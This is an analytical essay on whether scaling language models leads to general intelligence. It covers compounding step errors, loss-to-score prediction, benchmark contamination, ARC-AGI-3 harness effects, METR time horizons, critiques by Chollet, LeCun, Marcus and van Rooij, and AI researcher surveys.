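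Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Steps completed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 90% | 4% | 7 |
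| 95% | 21% | 14 |
| 99% | 74% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

When per-step accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% has this effect, as does going from 99.5% to 99.75%, though the gains look small and shrinking on a test of single steps. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. This also weakens Ord's argument about returns, which measures progress by how much the loss falls.

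The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

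All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models kept the total right for longer, with no sign of diminishing returns, although at most four sizes from each family were tested. But even the best of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

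Part of the reason is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and the more errors it contained, the more the model made. Larger models were just as vulnerable. The team suggests that this happens because pretraining rewards predicting likely continuations, and an error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors. If so, lowering the loss would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

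Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness. In a single turn, large models without written reasoning could complete no more than six additions, while OpenAI's GPT-5, reasoning at length, completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. By the formula, this implies an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single steps.

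A short computer program could do these sums perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real work, recovering from mistakes probably matters as much as avoiding them. Clark reports that models have progressed from 30-second to 12-hour tasks. If each step took ten seconds and models could not correct mistakes, their error rate per step would have had to fall from 21% to 0.016%. It seems more likely that models have also learned to notice and fix errors.

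### Predicting scores from loss

Some researchers have tried to predict the score on each task directly from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported success with this method. Only 18 of them (39%) were predictable, meaning that scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On the other tasks, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

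Lower loss does help on some of the 61% of tasks, because this classification counts a sudden jump in scores as unpredictable even though the larger models gain the ability. Only the tasks on which scores fell or had no trend suggest that lower loss brought no benefit, and some of those results may be due to how the experiment was set up. For example, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one set of models but showed one in another set that covered a wider range of loss.

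Small changes to the experiment also altered the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one study found a clean trend and another found scores that rose and fell, partly because the two used different numbers of answer choices. Results also depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. Models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve on one test when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but one collection seemed much better when they measured loss on computer code. Lourie and colleagues say their findings apply to current practice and that better methods might overcome the problem.

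Two of them have since suggested such a method. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame many unreliable scaling laws on poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a reliable law even for loss. With 64 they found a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to the settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These errors carry over to forecasts of task scores, so better tuning might make some of the irregular tasks predictable, but the team did not repeat the count of 46.

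The 2026 paper also relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. This is good evidence against the claim that loss is irrelevant to users, but it does not make new abilities predictable. The finding implies that two such models with a loss of 1.9 will do equally well on a test. It cannot be used to predict how well a model will do at 1.8 if nobody has trained one to that loss.

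Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model separately from the characteristics of each question. In the simplest version of the method, a model of ability t answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − t))

A model succeeds 2% of the time when its ability is four units below a question's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 98% when its ability is four units above. A steady rise in ability therefore looks like a jump on any single question, and scores on a test of similarly difficult questions will jump too. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that ability estimated this way rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that estimates of difficulty carry over between benchmarks.

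Predicting a model's success from the difficulty of each question is the most promising answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that no law governs abilities, but it requires knowing how difficult each question is. If every existing model fails a question, their answers show that it is hard but not how hard. The method therefore cannot predict when a model will first solve such a question, and these are the questions that matter most in a forecast of new abilities.

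### Whether the claim can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak version falsifiable but uninteresting, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. The strong version is important, but they argue that it is unfalsifiable. It does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so if one fails to appear, a believer can always say that the model was too small.

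If models with equal loss have equal ability, a developer who can predict loss can at least tell which of two training recipes will produce the more capable model, so calling the weak version uninteresting goes too far.

To address the strong version, they propose that researchers name particular abilities and register predictions about them before training, as psychologists do before experiments. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4. Before training finished, it recorded predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It grouped the problems by how well smaller models did on them and left out the 15 hardest. Its technical report says the predictions were generally accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI was predicting improvement at something smaller models could already partly do.

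To be falsifiable, a prediction of a new ability would have to be specific, for example that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will pass a certain unpublished test that every smaller model fails. If that prediction turned out false, a believer could still expect the ability at 10²⁸ FLOP. A series of failures would make the general claim that lower loss brings new abilities less plausible without strictly refuting it, as with most broad claims about technology.

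Correctly predicting a new ability would create a different difficulty for the strong hypothesis, because a predicted ability is not unexpected. In practice, believers in scaling would lose little by dropping the word "unexpected". They could also predict how many abilities will appear instead of which ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. A forecast that models trained with ten times the compute would beat chance on at least half of these tasks could have been tested even if no one knew in advance which half.

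Such a test would have to compare models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, because a new flagship model might pass for reasons other than lower pretraining loss.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

All these predictions need scores that measure ability, but OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, shows that scores can fail to do this. One reason is contamination. A model that has seen the problems in training may remember a solution instead of working it out. Contamination can also create a false scaling trend, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training text.

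The audit also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as little as 84%. A score of nearly 100%, such as the one in Stanford's AI Index, is therefore suspicious. To score that high, a model has to pass tests that reject some correct solutions, which is easier if it has already seen the accepted one.

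Contamination inflates models' scores and faulty tests lower them, so the combined effect on a trend is hard to predict, especially if one generation of models was trained on the answers and the previous one was not. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. This weakens the evidence of rapid progress based on it, but does not show that the models can't program.

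New, unpublished questions would prevent contamination, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question what an uncontaminated score would mean. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can infer a common faculty behind the scores. Language models' IQ test results lack these correlations, so GPT-4's reported IQ of 150 does not mean what it would for a person. Evolutionary theory also gives researchers a reason to test apes for an understanding of other minds, since apes compete and cooperate, but researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities to look for in a language model.

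The item-response results partly answer this doubt, because estimates that carry over from one benchmark to another suggest that the benchmarks have something in common. But the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook itself says that researchers have not settled what they are trying to measure in AI systems. A single number that rises with compute could reflect general ability, or only that developers improve many separate skills at once.

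### Claimed ceilings on accuracy

A stronger doubt is that scaling can't raise accuracy past a ceiling below 100%. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, puts this ceiling near 95% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

Shukla estimates the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. Two points cannot determine a ceiling, because S-shaped curves with many different ceilings pass through both. He reports that other families of curve gave similar results, but the ones he names also always level off.

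Shukla's inputs are also doubtful. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, Llama 3 needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, six times his figure. His two anchors would then differ in compute by a factor of 1.6, not 10. He also uses Hoffmann's 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although it is the exponent for model size. He therefore assumes the ceiling instead of deriving it. Any percentage score must flatten as it nears 100%, but raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 95% about doubles the length of task it can complete.

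Majumdar derives his ceiling from information theory, and it is better supported. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. Suppose a type of question has 1,024 equally likely answers, or 10 bits of uncertainty, and a prompt narrows them to two, leaving 1 bit. The ceiling is then 9/10. No model of any size can exceed it, because processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks.

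The ceiling does not limit the tasks that hopes for AGI mostly depend on. Majumdar puts it at 100% for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programming. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, it may be lower at first, but documents or further tests can raise it to 100%. It stays below 100% only for tasks whose right answer depends on taste, such as creative writing. People face the same limit on these tasks, since a person guessing which of two equally good endings a stranger prefers will also be wrong half the time.

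Majumdar's second limit concerns long outputs. If every step has at least a 1% chance of an unacceptable error, the chance of an acceptable result after 30 steps is at most e^(−0.3), or about 74%. The proof assumes that the error rate never falls below a fixed minimum and that later steps never undo an earlier mistake. Scaling might lower the error rate, and models that check and revise their work violate the second assumption. Majumdar also shows that a checker that corrects mistakes along the way slows the decline.

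As evidence, he compares the best scores on different kinds of benchmark. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models now get similar scores, the top scores are close to 100%, while on most writing benchmarks the top scores have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that developers have used far more reinforcement learning on mathematics because a program can check the answers.

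## Doubts that scaled-up systems will be generally intelligent

Someone can accept every scaling law and benchmark score and still expect present methods to fall short of general intelligence. On this view, bigger models get better at what their training rewards, but the training leaves something out. Critics disagree about whether the missing part is the ability to learn quickly and keep learning, a model of the physical world, or reliability in unfamiliar situations. One group of cognitive scientists goes further and claims to have proved that no method could feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data.

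### Learning quickly, and learning on the job

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In a simplified form of his formula, each task a system masters counts towards its intelligence in proportion to

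difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task beforehand, and experience is what it took in while learning. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed 100 practice games and the other 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Scaling up training data raises a model's skill, but it also raises the experience in the denominator of this fraction.

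People learn from far less data than models do. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many. Defenders of scaling often reply that evolution did the child's pretraining. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 800 gigabytes, so evolution can't have passed down a comparable store of knowledge. It more likely supplied a good way of learning, which Chollet thinks the models lack.

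Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a founding text for believers in scaling, but Sutton does not think language models are the right thing to scale. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also thinks they have no real goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake systems built on human text, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

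Reinforcement learning partly addresses Sutton's objection. A model that tries to fix a program and gets a score has both a goal and a consequence to learn from. But the learning normally stops when the developer releases the model, because its parameters then stay fixed.

Patel thinks the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job as people do. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays one note and is sent away, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. Patel argues that no set of notes would be good enough, and that human employees are useful largely because they pick up context and learn from small failures. He gave even odds that AI would do this as easily as people by 2032. In December 2025,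 he added that developers were paying heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if the models were about to learn such skills on the job.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). He said that agents forgot what users told them, could not use a computer well and would need about a decade of work. He also thought reinforcement learning was crude, because it uses a single score at the end of a long attempt to reward every step, including the bad ones. By February 2026 he was more impressed, writing that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. That judgement is about programming, however, and agents still don't retain what they learn from users.

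The best reply is that models can learn from the text in their context window. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that long contexts, together with broad training, might make learning on the job unnecessary for most purposes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. That is comparable to a new employee's first week of training, but employees keep learning for years. Agents can also write notes to themselves and reload them later, which lets them draw on much more information than the window can hold at once. Whether notes can replace practice probably depends on the job, and Patel's example of learning the saxophone is close to the worst case.

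### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who ran AI research at Meta for years before starting the company AMI Labs, thinks that predicting text is the wrong task. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building systems around a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in its world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. An ordinary language model has no separate step for comparing outcomes before it acts.

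LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is slightly more than the largest models have read, counting 30 trillion training tokens at about three bytes each. The child's data also shows how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them.

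The comparison is weaker than it looks, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add nothing. People born blind also become generally intelligent without this data. Interaction may matter more than the number of bytes. The chapter on embodied AI in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that text leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and that watching video does not teach a system how to act. A system that only observes typically learns correlations, but acting lets it test what causes what. But according to the chapter, a physical body is not strictly necessary for this, and there is no intrinsic obstacle to building such agents.

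LeCun's alternative has shown some promise. It predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it can learn that a car will turn without predicting how each leaf behind it will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model of this type, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. That is a good result from so little robot data, but the approach does not yet rival language models in most kinds of work.

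LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Believers in scaling can answer that a model trained on text may build a world model without anyone designing one, as the Othello experiments suggest. They can also train the same kind of network on images, video and robot data, as developers already do. LeCun's criticism of text would then be right, but it would not be a strong objection to scaling.

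### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training examples but badly to others. In one early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have learned the rule "copy the input", whereas the network had learned what each digit usually was. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and variables, alongside neural networks.

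In a 2022 post against what he called scaling maximalism, Marcus predicted that performance on some important tasks would not improve with scale. One example was a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to understand that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6%, and he suggested that getting stuck near 80% on even one such task might mean "game over for scaling". But people averaged only about 86% on the test, and within a year or so its creators found that GPT-4 could match them when told to reason step by step.

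Newer evidence for Marcus's view came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites the study as a challenge to the idea that such models already show sparks of general intelligence. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time, so the drop in accuracy may come from small errors adding up, as on other long tasks.

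Critics also found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. These objections don't explain why one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the river-crossing puzzle was rarer in the training data, and Marcus would expect models to do worse on less familiar problems.

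Many researchers share his preference for symbolic methods. In AAAI's survey for the same report, 61.8% of those who answered said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But a language model that writes and runs a program is already using symbolic methods. Marcus himself made this point in 2025, when he described models that use code interpreters as a vindication of his view. If he is right, his argument is against scaling a neural network by itself, which the leading companies no longer do.

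### A proof that learning is infeasible

The most ambitious argument of this kind is mathematical. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that training a system on data cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution of situations paired with things people might do in them. Her working conditions are generous. The examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and some program that behaves like a person is guaranteed to exist. The program she finds must fit within a given size, but it needs to choose a human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance:

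P(human-like choice) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

|B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| the number that people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the score of a random guesser. The length of the situation's description in bits is n, and ε(n) is an advantage that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and an advantage of 1/n, a program facing 1,000-bit situations would need to be right only 50.1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

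The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, fast program labels every example correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, which means, under standard assumptions, that the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

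Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could run it on the labelled examples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, no perfect program exists. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are decoys.

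In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but finds a gap in the step that connects it to learning human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to record human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to people, such as the output of a cryptographic function. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

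He replaces the situations with photographs from ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and the behaviours with the photographs' labels. The same proof would then show that no method can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps may make learning easier if the training data include them, and that people may carry out only algorithms close to known ones, whose code a model could have seen.

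Any real learning method also has inductive biases, which make it quicker to learn some patterns than others. A child who moves abroad learns to behave much like the people there, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't have them too.

Another gap between the theorem and the debate about scaling is that van Rooij and colleagues require a program to behave as people do, while most definitions of AGI require only that it can do the work people do. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster may choose moves that no grandmaster would consider.

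Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the milder claim that scaling a single model is not enough for AGI, but that a system of specialised agents could be. They argue that when one model learns many different tasks, the parameters that are best on average are not the best for any one of them. They also derive that if the data have D dimensions overall but each task needs only d, a single model's error falls as N^(−1/D) with N examples, and that of K specialists as K·N^(−1/d). Ignoring constants, with a trillion examples, D = 100 and d = 10, the specialists have lower error for up to about 12 tasks.

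The comparison assumes that each question almost always goes to the right specialist, and that the single model has no information about how the data are structured. A large neural network can learn such structure, and may in effect contain its own specialists. Like the theorem about Dr. Ingenia, this result assumes a learner with much less information than real ones have.

### The three ARC-AGI tests

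Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply it to a new grid. The tasks need only concepts young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each uses a different rule, so memorising answers should not help. In 2025 Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but combines several rules in one task.

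ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficient learning.

| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
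| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Under 5% (leading models at release) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long histories to make room for more.

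OpenAI had already complained about the standard approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

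The gap therefore seems to reflect memory more than reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because, without hidden reasoning, it wrote more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

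Astra's 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people, who didn't have to forget their thoughts between moves, but its 62.7% on the standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set the 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for another model, with its own harness raising Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

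Astra has overtaken people on ARC Prize's chosen measure of efficiency. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, so "humans can solve 100%" means that each game has been solved by some people, not that a typical person completes them all efficiently.

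ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, their rules never change at random and each has a fixed goal. Chollet's formula gives a further reason for caution, because counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Astra may also have trained on a vast number of similar games, which would count as priors. People bring years of experience to the test too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's preparation resembled the test.

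### Mathematics, long tasks and research

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers a program can check. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI later corrected errors across FrontierMath, where 42% of problems needed changes, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

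This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only handle problems close to ones they have seen, unless "close" includes much of modern mathematics. It is weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

METR's time horizon is a better measure of reliability. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this horizon at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released the previous August. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks.

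The 80% horizon is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. A simple curve with this property is

success rate = 1 / (1 + t/H)

where t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. If a model with a 16-hour horizon followed the same curve, it would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't measure success rates that high. But it shows how a model can be astonishing at long tasks and still be too unreliable to leave alone with short ones.

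Sceptics shouldn't treat this gap as fixed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. On the curve above, all the horizons grow in proportion, so a model with a tenfold longer 50% horizon would also have a tenfold longer 99% horizon. It would be more reliable on tasks of any given length, though each further nine of reliability would still need a roughly tenfold longer horizon.

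Open-ended research is a harder test, because no program checks the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written those papers then judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

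Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Astra had also not been released. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, because the agents managed the work that a computer can check but fell short on the work that takes judgement.

### How the arguments stand after 2026

The most weakened claim is that language models cannot work out something new from a few trials. Astra did so in games made to test this ability, and it needed less trial and error than people did. A defender of Chollet's definition must now argue from what Astra learned before the test or from skills outside such games. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By that standard, whether AGI has arrived is still an open question, although ARC-AGI-3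 lasted only about six months, while the first version lasted more than five years.

This evidence barely weakens Patel's argument about learning on the job. Astra's parameters did not change while it played. Everything it learned was in its notes and retained reasoning, and removing part of that record lowered its score by more than a third. A better system of records was enough to fix the problem, which can be read as good news for scaling, but a record of one game is small. No test described here checks whether a model gets better at a job over six months, as a new employee does.

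The results count against only part of LeCun's argument. He said that language models could not plan with a model of the world, but ARC Prize found Astra doing something very much like that. It recorded the positions of objects and the effects of each control in a compact notation it invented, and used these notes to plan several moves ahead. In a separate trial with a tool for running code, it built game simulators and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. All of this happened in grids where every action has a definite effect, so it is not evidence about whether such a system could cope with a kitchen. The 12% success rate of robots in household tasks is still more relevant to that question.

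Astra's private notation also supports Marcus, since it consists of symbols and rules. His claim that networks cannot learn such rules now looks wrong, at least for networks that write their reasoning down. His complaint about reliability holds up better, given the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI, and ARC Prize agrees with him.

van Rooij and colleagues would not be moved by any of these scores. They argue that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This protects their conclusion from benchmarks, but it leaves the conclusion resting on the proof, and the proof has the gap that Guerzhoy found.

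### What AI researchers expected

The most quoted evidence of researchers' opinions, a survey in AAAI's March 2025 report, is older than nearly all of these results. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought, in the AAAI report's wording, that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

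About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may also come from a self-selected part of the sample.

The question's wording is a bigger problem for interpreting the result than the survey's sample. "Current AI approaches" is broader than language models, and the survey took place when reasoning models were only a few months old. Someone who answered "unlikely" might have counted reinforcement learning at today's scale as a new approach. The answer also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI, because a researcher can think that AGI needs one more idea and expect that idea next year.

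No later survey seems to have repeated the question. In the closest recent one, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if that happened. The experts answered in April and May, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still close to zero.

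## Doubts about AGI as a target and a turning point

The debate over whether scaled-up models will be generally intelligent assumes that people would recognise general intelligence if a developer built it. Some critics doubt this and argue that AGI has no agreed meaning, that no line separates general systems from narrow ones, or that AGI is a poor goal for research. Doubt about AGI's impact is separate, because a person can accept a definition of AGI, expect a company to meet it next year and still think the economy will take decades to change.

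### Rival definitions

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later proposal, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Both examples appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A program without a body would fail both tests, even if it could prove any theorem.

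In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort modern definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and they find a serious flaw in each kind.

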